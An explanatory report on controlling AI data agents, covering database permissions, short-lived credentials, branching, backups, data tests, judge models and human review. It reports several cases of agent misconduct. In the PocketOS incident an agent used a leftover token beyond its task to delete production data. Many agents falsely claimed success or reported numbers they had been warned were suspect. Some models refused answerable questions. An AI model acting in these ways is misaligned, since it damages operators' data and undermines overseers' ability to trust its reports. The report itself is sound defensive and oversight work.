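The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, recommends giving every agent a distinct identity, keeping a register of approved agents, and preventing agents from changing their own permissions or writing to the logs. It also advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out much of the work companies already give them.

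In PostgreSQL, the small shop could set up an account for its revenue agent like this:

```sql
CREATE ROLE revenue_agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON orders, items TO revenue_agent;
GRANT SELECT (customer_id, city) ON customers TO revenue_agent;
```

The account can read the orders, the items and two columns of the customer table. The database rejects a `DELETE` or a query for customers' email addresses.

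A read-only account can sometimes change data, because it can call stored functions that run with their owner's permissions. PostgreSQL lets every account call a new function by default, so an administrator has to check these functions too.

### Credentials that expire

The PocketOS agent found a powerful token in a file, still valid long after the job it was created for. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that credentials expire when a job ends and that extra rights be granted only for the step that needs them.

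It is safer still if the agent never holds the credential. The agent can send its query to a small program that keeps the password, logs in to the database and returns only the result. The password then can't end up in the model's prompt or in the trace.

Railway, the cloud provider in the PocketOS case, offers a similar connection for AI tools. According to Abdelwahab, the user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can reach, and the agent gets a short-lived token that is not stored on the computer's disk. He claims that an agent cannot "go rogue" because the connection gives it a fixed set of tools. That is a vendor's promise, and the connection would not help if the agent found an older token elsewhere on the same laptop.

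Short-lived credentials also don't prevent damage while the job is running. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a token that expires after ten minutes would not have expired in time to stop it.

### Rules for the person asking

When the shop's Berlin manager asked a shared agent for revenue, the answer included Munich's orders, because the database applied its row-level rules to the agent's account rather than the manager's. To prevent this, the agent's software can pass the manager's identity to the database with every query. The database then allows only what both the manager and the agent may see, and returns Berlin's 200.

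This does not help with a nightly job, because no user makes the request. If the job writes both branches' revenue to a new table, the shop has to set row-level rules on that table as well.

Access to combined results is harder to control. A manager may be allowed to see each of two tables but not what an agent can infer by joining them. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) raised this problem in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST. They asked the public how to decide whether a user may see what an agent has aggregated, but did not offer an answer. The draft received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a November talk by Galluzzo (2026), who co-wrote the draft.

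### Limits on query cost

Many warehouses let an administrator cap how much data a query may read, and refuse a larger query before it starts. A cap of half a terabyte would have blocked all 40 queries that cost the shop $1,200 in the earlier example. But at $6 per terabyte, 40 queries at the cap would still cost $120, so the shop also needs a daily budget.

A time limit on the server stops a runaway query even if the agent has stopped waiting for it. But in PostgreSQL, any account can change its own time limit with a single command. The default limit protects against accidents, but a firm limit has to be enforced by software the agent doesn't control. Either limit will sometimes stop a legitimate query, such as a year-end report that needs the whole table.

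### How narrow permissions can be

Permission to use a tool can still be too broad. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege also has to cover whether the current step needs the tool, which object the agent may use it on, how much data the tool returns to the model, and which permissions a sub-agent inherits. For instance, a tool that deletes test orders should accept only the address of the test database.

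These rules are hard to write for an agent. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that an ordinary app has a developer who can specify what it needs, while an agent may have only a user who types a request and knows little about security. The agent's needs are also hard to predict. If the shop's manager asks why revenue fell, the agent may need delivery records that nobody thought to include in the rules.

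Refusing too many of an agent's requests can make a company less safe, because a frustrated administrator may grant access to everything. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore calls on researchers to measure wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks a system prevents. The paper reports that the field has no agreed way to do so.

A reasonable compromise is to let the agent read widely among tables without sensitive data, but write only to a copy.

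### Transactions and branches

A transaction makes the database save several changes together or not at all, as in the earlier query that replaced a day's revenue. This protects only against incomplete changes. If the `DELETE` and the `INSERT` both run but the new figure is wrong, the database still saves it.

Transactions are also unsuitable for work that has to wait for review. Reviewers can't normally see the changes until the transaction ends, and an open transaction can block other jobs. A pipeline may also write to several systems that can't share a transaction.

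A branch is an isolated version of the data that an agent can change for hours or days. Modern systems create one without copying the stored files. The branch starts as a list of pointers to the same files as the original. When the agent changes rows, the database writes them to a new file, and only the branch's list points to it. Production therefore stays the same even if the agent deletes every row in the branch.

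In *Git4Data*, Gou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared branching a 100-gigabyte table with copying it in full. Creating a branch took 0.20 seconds and 314 kilobytes of storage, while a full copy took 114.6 seconds and 34 gigabytes. After 1,000 row changes, the database listed the differences between branch and original in 0.19 seconds, compared with 316 seconds for an ordinary SQL query. Most of the researchers work for MatrixOrigin, which makes the database.

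*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026), a more independent test, found that existing systems trade off fast branching against fast reads. Neon's branches barely slowed reads, but creating one took 25 times as long as in its competitor Dolt, and switching took 1,500 times as long. In Dolt, reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. No system could run all the test workloads at scale.

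In these workloads, agents create up to thousands of branches to try out alternatives. A company that creates one branch per pipeline change has little reason to worry about the trade-off.

### One change from branch to rollback

Suppose the shop's daily revenue table includes refunded orders and shows 350 for 5 October. The finance department wants refunds subtracted. An agent gets permission to change a draft of the table, but not the live one. In the system by Gou and colleagues, the main commands would look like this:

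```sql
CREATE SNAPSHOT v1 FOR TABLE daily_revenue;
DATA BRANCH CREATE TABLE draft FROM daily_revenue{snapshot='v1'};
-- the agent rebuilds the draft, and the checks run on it
CREATE SNAPSHOT v2 FOR TABLE draft;
DATA BRANCH DIFF daily_revenue{snapshot='v1'} AGAINST draft{snapshot='v2'};
-- a person approves the differences
DATA BRANCH MERGE draft{snapshot='v2'} INTO daily_revenue WHEN CONFLICT FAIL;
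```

A snapshot is a named, frozen version of a table. The agent makes a mistake on its first attempt, when it joins the orders to their items and counts each order once per item:

| Step | What happens | Draft | Live table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch | The shop freezes the live table as v1 and creates the draft from it | 350 | 350 |
| Build | The agent subtracts the refund but multiplies the other orders | 800 | 350 |
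| Check | A test finds more revenue than the orders table contains, and the agent corrects its query | 300 | 350 |
| Approve | Someone in finance sees that 350 will become 300 and agrees | 300 | 350 |
| Publish | A separate account merges v2 into the live table | 300 | 300 |
| Roll back | The shop restores v1 | – | 350 |

The merge uses the frozen version v2, so the agent can't alter the draft between approval and publication. `WHEN CONFLICT FAIL` cancels the merge if another job has changed the same row in the meantime. The agent must not be able to use the account that publishes, or it could skip the check and the approval.

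A pipeline has to publish tables that depend on each other at the same time. *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that updates one table and fails before it updates the two that depend on it. Anyone who then reads all three gets a mixture of new and old data. To prevent this, the data platform Bauplan, where some of the researchers work, runs the whole pipeline on a temporary branch, then merges all the tables at once. If the run fails, the live tables stay as they were and the branch remains available for investigation.

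Rolling back takes more steps than the table shows. Suppose the shop publishes the change on 6 October and discovers the next morning that its bonus scheme needs revenue before refunds. By then the nightly job has added a row for 6 October, which v1 does not contain. After restoring v1, the shop has to recalculate that row. It also has to restore the old query, or the next nightly job will subtract refunds again.

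### What branches leave open

A branch can carry an error back into production. Sheng and colleagues found an example using software that searches for sequences of permitted steps with a bad outcome. A run fails halfway and leaves its branch behind, then another agent starts work from that branch and later merges its own result along with the failed run's incomplete tables. Hiding failed branches would prevent this, according to *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (2026), but it would also stop an agent from resuming a long job from the point where it failed.

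Two changes that are harmless separately can also cause damage together. Suppose one agent deletes a customer who has no orders from the shop's customer table, while another, on a different branch, adds an order for that customer. Both merges succeed because the agents changed different rows, and the shop is left with an order whose customer is no longer in the table. Gou and colleagues list this as an open problem. Their comparison and merge commands also require both versions to have compatible columns, which is a serious gap because data engineers routinely add or change columns.

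A branch of the warehouse does not cover files or other databases that the same task changes. *Chronos* (2026) is a prototype that branches several kinds of data store together.

Bauplan's figures suggest that branching is no longer the bottleneck. The company says it creates 95% of branches within about 80 milliseconds and that only about ten merges in 100,000 conflict. These are its own numbers, and its branch totals don't agree. In March, *Querying Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) reported over a million new branches in one quarter, but in July Sheng and colleagues put the total to date at hundreds of thousands. They expect human review to become the next bottleneck, because agents can produce branches far faster than people can read them.

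### Actions outside the database

Restoring a table does not cancel an email or a stock order. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that developers can always roll back an agent's context (the text it works from), but only some of the agent's effects on the outside world.

The obvious precaution is to delay such actions. *Cordon*, a research prototype (Chen and Dong, 2026), keeps the agent's reversible changes in a separate copy. Anything that would leave the system waits in an outbox until the whole task passes validation. The shop's order for 30 days of stock would wait there until a person or a program had checked the forecast. But such actions can't always wait, for example when the agent needs the supplier's reply to continue.

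Another approach is to prepare, for each step, a counter-action that would undo it. *POLAR* (2026) describes two earlier systems that do this. SagaLLM works out the counter-actions in advance and runs them in reverse order after a failure, while STRATUS has a separate undo agent that keeps a list of what to reverse. A counter-action may fail, for example if a supplier refuses to cancel a stock order. SagaLLM's counter-actions can also be wrong, because a language model writes them.

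### Getting lost data back

With delayed deletion, the provider first hides the data and erases it later. Railway already delayed deletions made on its website by 48 hours, and after the PocketOS incident it extended this delay to deletions made through its API. Abdelwahab says the company now also delays the deletion of backups.

This protects against the deletion of a storage volume, but not against deletions made inside the database. In a thread on Railway's support forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted a live database's tables with an SQL command asked for the same kind of recovery PocketOS had received. A reply called the two cases "very different scenarios", because the PocketOS deletion went through Railway's own systems.

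Table versions help people recover from SQL mistakes. The database keeps old rows for a while, so an administrator can query or restore the table as it was at an earlier time. Named snapshots last until someone deletes them, but they take up more storage as the table changes.

Backups are the last resort, so the agent's credentials must not give access to them, though by default they often do. Railway documents a command-line tool that can both manage a database and delete its backups, with an option to skip the confirmation. The team should keep at least one copy in a separate account whose password isn't stored on any developer's laptop, preferably in storage that blocks all deletions for a fixed period. It should also practise restoring that copy, since an untested backup may be incomplete.

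Suppose the shop has a 48-hour deletion delay, keeps table versions for seven days in the same storage as the data, and keeps separate backups for 90 days:

| Damage | Delayed deletion | Table versions | Separate backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the storage volume | Helps for 48 hours | Lost with the volume | Help |
| The agent deletes a table with SQL | No help | Usually help for seven days | Help |
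| Wrong amounts, noticed the next day | No help | Help | Help |
| Wrong amounts, noticed after three weeks | No help | Expired | Help |
| Customer data emailed to a stranger | No help | No help | No help |

### How much loss and how long a wait

AWS's *Disaster Recovery (DR) objectives* defines two targets that companies set for recovery. The recovery point objective is the maximum acceptable time since the last point to which data can be restored, which limits how much recent data a company may lose. The recovery time objective is the maximum acceptable delay between the interruption of a service and its restoration.

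Suppose the shop accepts losing up to one hour of orders and an outage of up to four hours. It makes a backup every night at 02:00. At 17:00 an agent deletes the orders table, and by 20:00 the shop has restored the backup. The three-hour outage is within the target, but the shop has lost the 15 hours of orders placed since 02:00. With nightly backups, the loss could have reached almost 24 hours. To meet the one-hour target, the shop needs hourly backups or a continuous log of changes that it can replay up to the moment before the deletion.

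Faster backups need more storage, and limiting data loss can require different spending from limiting recovery time. A company could lose only seconds of data and still need two days to restore the database if it is large or nobody knows the procedure. DataTalks.Club, for example, recovered all its data, but only after 24 hours.

The targets fit a sudden deletion better than a silent error. Suppose an agent corrupts order amounts at noon on Monday and someone notices at noon on Friday. The shop has made four backups since then, all with the wrong amounts. The last clean backup is from 02:00 on Monday, and restoring it over the live database would erase 106 hours of orders. The shop should restore it as a second database and copy back only the damaged amounts. Railway warns that its in-place restore overwrites the current data, so the person doing this has to choose the right command.

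### The price of keeping copies

Every branch, snapshot and backup of the customer table contains personal data. Deleting a customer's row from the live table leaves her address in these copies, as it does in traces. The shop has 90 days of backups, plus any snapshots that someone named and forgot. Keeping copies longer gives the shop more time to undo a mistake, but it also retains data that the shop may have promised to delete. The shop can reduce this problem by setting an expiry date on every copy and keeping a list of pending erasures to repeat after each restoration.

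The shop can also replace names and addresses with invented ones before it gives an agent a branch. This limits the exposure of personal data, but the agent may miss faults that exist only in the real data, such as two spellings of the same address.

Restoring data does not reverse what people have already seen or done. If the Berlin manager has seen Munich's revenue, correcting the permissions only prevents further disclosure. If the shop paid bonuses based on the wrong table, it has to ask its employees for the money back or accept the loss.

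## Which automated checks catch wrong results before they are used?

Software can test a result before anyone acts on it, and most of the useful tests are older than AI agents. They are good at finding duplicated rows, lost rows and outdated data, but often miss cases where an agent has answered the wrong question. Recent experiments suggest that a check prevents far more errors if it can block a result than if it only warns the agent.

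### Ordinary data tests

A data test is usually a query for rows that break a rule. In dbt, a test passes if the query finds none. dbt's documentation page *Add data tests to your DAG* lists four ready-made tests. For the small shop, they could require every order number to be unique, no order number to be missing, every order status to come from a list of allowed values, and every customer in the orders table to exist in the customer table. The last test would fail because the customer on the shop's third order is not in the customer table.

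Teams can write their own queries for any other test. Common ones compare the row count with the source's, check that the newest row is recent enough (freshness), or compare a total with a trusted figure, such as the payment provider's monthly statement. dbt recommends running tests whenever someone changes the code and every time the pipeline runs, because the source data can change even if the code doesn't.

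To catch the wrong revenue of 850, the shop can compare the totals before and after the join. Suppose the agent saves the joined rows in a table called `orders_with_items`:

```sql
SELECT before_join, after_join
FROM (SELECT SUM(amount) AS before_join FROM orders) AS a
CROSS JOIN (SELECT SUM(amount) AS after_join FROM orders_with_items) AS b
WHERE before_join <> after_join;
```

The query returns one row, containing 350 and 850, so the test fails and the pipeline can stop. Someone can write this test without knowing the correct revenue, as long as they know that joining the tables should not change the total.

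Comparing row counts would also catch this error, because three orders become six rows. But it would miss the error in the query that joins the orders to both the items and the customers and returns 250. That query produces three rows, the same number as in the orders table, because the first order appears twice, the second once and the third not at all.

Missing values can let wrong data pass a test. If the joined table is empty, its total is NULL, so the comparison gives "unknown" and the test above passes. Writing `IS DISTINCT FROM` instead of `<>` fixes this. dbt's uniqueness test skips missing values, so a table with no order numbers would pass it.

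Constraints, rules that the database enforces on every new row, have a similar gap. *Time to Move on* (2026), a paper about query languages, points out that SQL treats "unknown" as false in a filter but effectively as true in a constraint. If a constraint requires the refund status to be "yes" or "no", the database still accepts an order with no status.

The right test depends on the cause of the error:

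| Wrong revenue | Cause | A test that catches it | A test that misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850 | A join repeats orders | Totals before and after the join | Allowed values |
| 250 | One join repeats orders and another drops one | Totals before and after the join | Row count |
| Yesterday's figure | The nightly loading job failed | Freshness | Totals before and after the join |
| 350 | An agent filled the empty refund column with "no" | Refund total from the payment provider | Missing values, allowed values |
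| 350 | The agent did not know that finance subtracts refunds | Finance's own monthly revenue | All the others |

Software can also generate data tests, but these tests tend to be generic. Amazon's Deequ, for example, examines a sample of the data and suggests rules that fit it. *PrismaDV* (2026) argues that such rules overlook what later tasks need from the data, so engineers add rules by hand after something has gone wrong. In *A Multi-Layer Testing Framework for Automated Data Quality Assurance* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini wrote 25 dbt tests for three small tables of sports data. All 25 ran, but only 9 were useful. Of the rest, 4 were redundant and 12 did not help find further faults.

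### Tests written by the same agent

An agent that writes both a query and its tests may repeat the same mistake in the tests. Suppose the shop's agent mistakenly joins the orders to their items to calculate revenue. It might write a test that uses the same join and expects 850, and the test would pass.

In *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026), Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis measured this effect on general Python programming tasks. They collected faulty programs written by five models and asked each model to write tests for its own programs. To catch a fault, the tests had to fail on the faulty program and pass on a correct one. Models caught about 14% of the faults when they wrote the tests in the same conversation as the program, and about 25% when they wrote them in a new conversation that contained only the task description.

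When a model could see the faulty program, adding the task description barely helped, which suggests that the model mostly relied on the program to decide what was correct. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes the same problem: a model assumes the faulty behaviour is intended and writes a test that requires it. When Konstantinou and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 question and revise its own tests, it produced nearly twice as many but still caught fewer faults than when it saw only the description.

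The faults in this experiment were deliberately subtle and most of the models were small, so a current agent may catch a much larger share. But all five models did significantly better when they could not see the program. In *Coding Triangle* (2025), the tests that models wrote still caught some errors in their own solutions, although the solutions passed them too easily.

It is better to have the tests written before the query, or in a separate conversation, so that the agent doesn't copy a mistake from the code into the tests. The agent can still misread the request both times. If the request mentions only "revenue", for example, the agent may forget to account for refunds in both the query and the tests. Comparing totals before and after a join avoids this problem, because the comparison works whether or not refunds are deducted from revenue.

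### Checks on each step of an analysis

Data tests usually inspect a finished table, but an agent can go wrong several steps earlier. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 580 runs in which DS-STAR, a data-science agent that repeatedly verifies its own work, scored zero. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent delivered a normal-looking but wrong result without reporting a problem. The tasks came from the benchmarks DABStep, KramaBench (questions about large collections of mixed files) and DA-Code (data preparation, machine learning and exploratory analysis).

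The team then built RADAR, a harness that checks an agent's choices as it works. The agent has to submit each operation in a fixed form that names the input tables. RADAR records observed properties of each table, such as its columns and row count, and compares each new query with that record before running it.

One of RADAR's rules rejects a join without a key, or join condition, unless the agent states that the join should return every combination of rows. In one task, an agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side. Without RADAR, it left out the key and got 25 rows. With RADAR, it matched the rows by rank.

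Another rule rejects queries that filter for a value the column does not contain. If a query filters for the country "United States" but the column contains only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects the query and shows the agent the actual values. It does this only when it has a complete list of the column's values, which it confirms by comparing the length of the list with the number of distinct values in the column. If the agent has seen only the first 20 rows, "United States" might appear further down, so RADAR lets the query run.

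When a result is empty, RADAR adds information about the filter values and join keys and lets the agent decide whether to try again, because an empty result can be correct.

| Outcome on 1,054 tasks | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| No result delivered | 84 | 24 |
| Delivered results with a transformation error, such as a bad join | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Delivered results with the wrong scope or selection of data | 17.6% | 15.6% |

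Both systems used DeepSeek V4 Flash. RADAR reduced silent errors by 28.6%, mostly by preventing transformation errors. Scope errors hardly fell and made up more than half of the silent errors that remained. That is expected with rules like these, because a filter for 2024 is valid even if the user meant 2025.

The rules were only partly responsible for the improvement, because RADAR also gives the agent better information about the files before it starts. Silent errors rose from 289 to 377 when the checks and their feedback were switched off, and to 409 when the checks stayed on but the agent didn't get the initial information.

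The checks did not make the agent slow or expensive. On KramaBench's 104 tasks, RADAR cost $1.16 in model fees and took 89 seconds per task, compared with $3.47 and 307 seconds for DS-STAR. RADAR did slightly worse on DABStep's easy tasks, with 80.6% correct instead of 86.1%.

RADAR's designers did the audit themselves and examined only runs that scored zero, so the counts leave out partly wrong results. About 28% of the results RADAR delivered were still silently wrong. Neither of its two rules would have stopped the shop's figure of 850, because that join has a valid key and the query has no filter.

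### Warning the agent or withholding the number

Agents often get data through an API, an interface that lets programs send requests to each other. If an agent gets the name of a filter slightly wrong, some APIs ignore the filter, count every record and report success. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research APIs with plausible mistakes and found silent failures in 11. In the worst case, the chemistry database ChEMBL returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225.

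The researchers compared several ways to protect agents from wrong API results. They had seven open models count how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions, and used six types of fault to make the API return wrong counts. Each fault persisted, so repeating the request did not help. Some of the protections included a count check, which sends the API extra queries to see whether its numbers are consistent.

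| Protection | Wrong answers when the API was faulty |
|---|---|
| None | 74.0% |
| A judge model advises the agent | 71.7% |
| A judge model can block the number | 70.8% |
| A judge model sees the count check and advises | 71.2% |
| A judge model sees the count check and can block | 6.1% |
| The count check triggers a warning | 70.1% |
| The same warning, and the agent may answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
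| The harness withholds any number that fails the count check | 1.7% |

A judge model is a second language model that assesses the agent's work. On its own, it achieved almost nothing, even with the power to block, because a wrong count looks like any other number. When it could see the results of the count check, it flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs. But when the judge could only advise, the agent still reported the number in 77.4% of flagged runs. Many agents mentioned the warning and expressed less confidence when they reported it.

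Allowing the agent to answer "cannot be determined" helped some models much more than others. After a warning, the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% across models. When the harness withheld the number, that share was at most 4% for every model.

Newer models had the same problem. Without protection, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong count in 89.4% of the faulty runs, more than the average open model. A warning reduced this to 11.3%, but GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna still gave wrong counts more than half the time after a warning. Withholding the number reduced wrong counts to at most 1.4% for all three models. The count check could detect most of the faults in these tests, so the 1.7% and 1.4% figures show the value of acting on a good check, not how often a company's agent would be wrong.

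### The count check and missing values

The count check tests whether the number of rows that meet a condition plus the number that do not equals the total number of rows. Suppose an agent asks an API how many of the shop's three orders were refunded and gets the right answer, 1. The harness also requests the number of orders that were not refunded, which is 2, and the total number of orders, which is 3. Since 1 + 2 = 3, the answer passes.

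If the API ignores the refund filter, it returns 3 for all three questions. Two of the answers should add up to the third, and 3 + 3 is not 3, so the harness withholds the number. If a request has several conditions, the harness repeats the check for each one.

A simple SQL version of this check breaks if values are missing. Suppose the refund column again contains "no" for the first order, "yes" for the second and NULL for the third:

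```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE refunded = 'yes';   -- 1
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE refunded <> 'yes';  -- 1
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders;                          -- 3
```

Both filters leave out the third order because of its missing value. *No More Nulls!* (2023) gives an even stranger example, the filter `WHERE R.x = R.x`, which drops the rows where `x` is missing even though it looks as if it must keep every row.

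Here the two groups add up to 2, not 3, so the harness would withhold a number even though the database answered the query correctly. Counting the missing values as a third group with `WHERE refunded IS NULL` fixes this, since 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Dip and colleagues acknowledge that their version does not do this.

Even the corrected check shows only that the data source answered the query it received. If the agent sums revenue with `refunded <> 'yes'` and gets 100 instead of 300, the three counts still add up. An ordinary SQL database rarely ignores a filter, so the count check is most useful for APIs and other tools between an agent and the data.

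For misnamed filters, an even simpler check worked just as well. The harness rejected any filter name that was not on the API's published list. In a test on nine real APIs, agents with slightly wrong documentation gave wrong answers 89.8% of the time without protection and 21.0% with this check. The share of correct answers rose from 3.5% to 70.8%, probably because the rejection often showed the agent the valid names.

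### Judge models and false claims of success

Companies also use judge models to decide whether an agent has finished its task. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested how well these models detect false success, where an agent claims to have completed a task but the database shows that it did not. For example, an airline's agent might tell a customer that a refund has gone through when there is no record of one.

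The main data came from 9,876 simulated customer-service runs with eight model families. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 (36%) ended in a false claim of success. The rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

Advani asked five judge models to distinguish false successes from real ones, using several prompts. The study measured AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. The best result was 0.64, and giving that judge the full task specification did not improve it.

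The judges rated a run as more likely to be complete if the agent said that it had "successfully" done something, whether or not it had. As a result, they rated agents that admitted failure lower than agents that falsely claimed success. In another set of tasks, which involved personal apps, the agents wrote no closing message. The judges then seemed to treat a long series of actions as a sign of success, and the best judge scored 0.54.

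A simple statistical classifier, trained on the words in earlier runs, scored 0.83 on the customer-service tasks. If a company reviewed the 10% of runs rated most suspicious, it would find 72% of the false successes using the classifier and 13% using the best judge, but half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms. The classifier also needs training examples from the same kind of work. It scored only about 0.67 when trained on airline tasks and used on retail tasks, or vice versa.

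None of these tasks involved data engineering, and the judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. For much data work, a company can avoid the problem by checking the database directly. If an agent claims to have loaded the orders for 5 October, a query can count the rows for that date.

Judges can also reject correct work. In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026), a small OpenAI model wrongly flagged 17% of the correct queries about a financial database. The most common reason was that the query did not prove that a value it searched for, such as a year, existed in the database. More information about the schema resolved 7 of the 18 false alarms, and the other 11 were disputes about interpretation.

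### Errors that no check on structure can find

Structural checks compare queries, tables and results with each other, but they cannot determine what the user meant. If the shop's agent reports revenue of 350 when the figure finance wants is 300, every order number can still be unique, the data current and the sum correct. The checks can also pass when the agent uses the wrong quarter or the wrong definition of a customer.

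To find such errors, a check needs information from outside the query and its tables. This could be an agreed metric definition, an execution contract that someone in finance has read, an expert-written answer to the same question, or a trusted total. A trusted company total still won't reveal that the agent assigned 50 of Munich's revenue to Berlin, because the mistake doesn't change the total.

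Checks on structure also miss wrong data that is internally consistent. After completing their system, Dip and colleagues wrote six new types of fault and tested the harness on them without a model. Withholding reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%. One fault made the API match words that only shared a stem with the search term. The counts always added up because this happened in every query.

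### What it costs to withhold an answer

A check that withholds a wrong number still leaves the user without the right one. In the main experiment by Dip and colleagues, the harness gave the user no count in 95.8% of the faulty runs. The share of correct answers in those runs fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, but accuracy did not change when the API worked properly.

If a company asks 1,000 questions and the API is faulty for a quarter of them, withholding flagged answers would, at the measured rates, prevent about 200 wrong answers and hold back about 35 right ones. That is worthwhile for a figure that triggers stock orders, but less so if the API is rarely faulty and the check often raises false alarms.

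When most of an agent's answers are correct, false alarms can outnumber the errors a judge catches. Suppose an agent gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a judge flags 17% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. It would flag 153 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so about two thirds of the flagged answers would be withheld unnecessarily. People who keep finding nothing wrong with flagged answers will eventually override the judge or switch it off.

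Agents can also be too cautious. When the three GPT-5.6 models had to run the count check themselves, they gave few wrong answers, but their accuracy with a working API fell from 92.1% to 20.4%. The researchers think the models mostly refused to answer.

Letting the harness repair a number can produce more correct answers, but it is risky. On the six new faults, a version that recalculated failed counts by another method returned 79 correct answers in 216 tasks, compared with 41 for a version that withheld them. It also returned 102 wrong answers, and it marked 49 wrong repairs as verified.

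A sensible compromise is to block a result only when it breaks a rule that must always hold, and to issue a warning otherwise. dbt lets teams choose between a warning and an error for each test. The warning should go to a person, since most of the agents in these experiments reported the suspect number anyway.

Checks also cost money to run. The count check needs two extra queries for each condition, so a request with three conditions needs six. On the shop's five-terabyte table of website visits, where a full scan costs $30, those six queries could add $180 to the cost of answering a single question.

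When a pipeline withholds a result, it usually leaves the last good table in place instead of publishing the new one. Any dashboard that reads the table then needs to show the date of its data, or people will mistake yesterday's revenue for today's.

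## What should people review, and who answers for the result?

Even with automated checks, people have to decide whether an agent answered the right question and take responsibility for the result. Both take time from someone who knows the data, and agents produce work much faster than people can read it. A company therefore has to choose what to review and give its reviewers more than the agent's final answer.

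### What a reviewer has to see

Suppose the small shop's finance department asks a data agent to subtract refunds from the daily revenue table, starting on 1 October. On the evening of 5 October the agent reports that a draft is ready. A useful review page would have six entries:

| What the reviewer sees | Entry for this change | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The question as the agent interpreted it | Subtract refunds from daily revenue | The start date is missing |
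| Tables and definitions used | Orders table, finance's definition of net revenue | The agent used the wrong source |
| The query | Old and new versions side by side | A join counts orders twice |
| Changed rows | 35 daily figures, 30 of them in September | The change goes further than the request |
| Checks run | Totals before and after the join: passed. Comparison with the payment provider: not run | Nobody has tested the refunds |
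| Dependent reports | Dashboard, forecast, bonus scheme | The bonus scheme needs revenue before refunds |

The agent has recalculated September, which finance has already reported. A careful reader could work this out from the query, but would notice much more easily that 35 figures changed when only five should have.

Software should fill in the last five entries directly from the trace, the database and the lineage records. If the agent writes the whole page, the reviewer is checking the agent's description of its work, and agents sometimes report success when they have failed.

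A one-off answer changes no rows, so its reviewer mainly needs to see how the agent interpreted the question, which sources it used and what query it ran. For figures in a written report, *Beyond fabrication* recommends asking which run produced a number, because finding the same number somewhere in the output files does not prove that it belongs to the claim. The paper's automated checker could certify 23% of claims, with over 90% precision. The paper advises sending the rest to people, although most of those claims were traceable too. It also recommends having software insert numbers from the result files so that the agent doesn't retype them.

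### Why approving everything fails

If agents propose 40 changes a day and each takes 20 minutes to review, the reviews take 13 hours and 20 minutes. A reviewer with four hours a day could properly review 12 of the 40. To get through all of them in that time, the reviewer would have to spend only six minutes on each.

The best evidence on what happens under this kind of pressure comes from software development. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI. They analysed 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they take effect) from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90% of them.

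The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment. By these figures, the number of pull requests that got no human comment roughly quadrupled. Reviewers probably did not read twice as much code with the same care, although an approval without a comment can follow a careful reading.

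The company did not see a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are weak because they miss defects that nobody has found. They would be even weaker for data work, where a wrong revenue figure may never lead anyone to reverse a change. The evidence also comes from only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

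He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, and tracking the code that people no longer read. Otherwise, reviewers make that decision by approving changes they don't have time to review.

### Do people notice wrong queries and analyses?

Reviewers with enough time still miss a lot. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) gave 12 database questions to 20 people who knew SQL. Half wrote the queries by hand, and half used a commercial tool that generated them with GPT-4o and let users edit them. The tool's users took 31% less time per question but got 46% of the answers right, compared with 64% for those working by hand. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

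One task was to count the authors named Adam. Four of the ten people using the tool submitted a query that also matched surnames such as Adams, so it returned 39 instead of 21. Even on tasks where users of the tool made a positive remark, such as saying that the query looked correct, 10 of 23 answers were wrong. The study does not show what share of the tool's wrong queries people caught.

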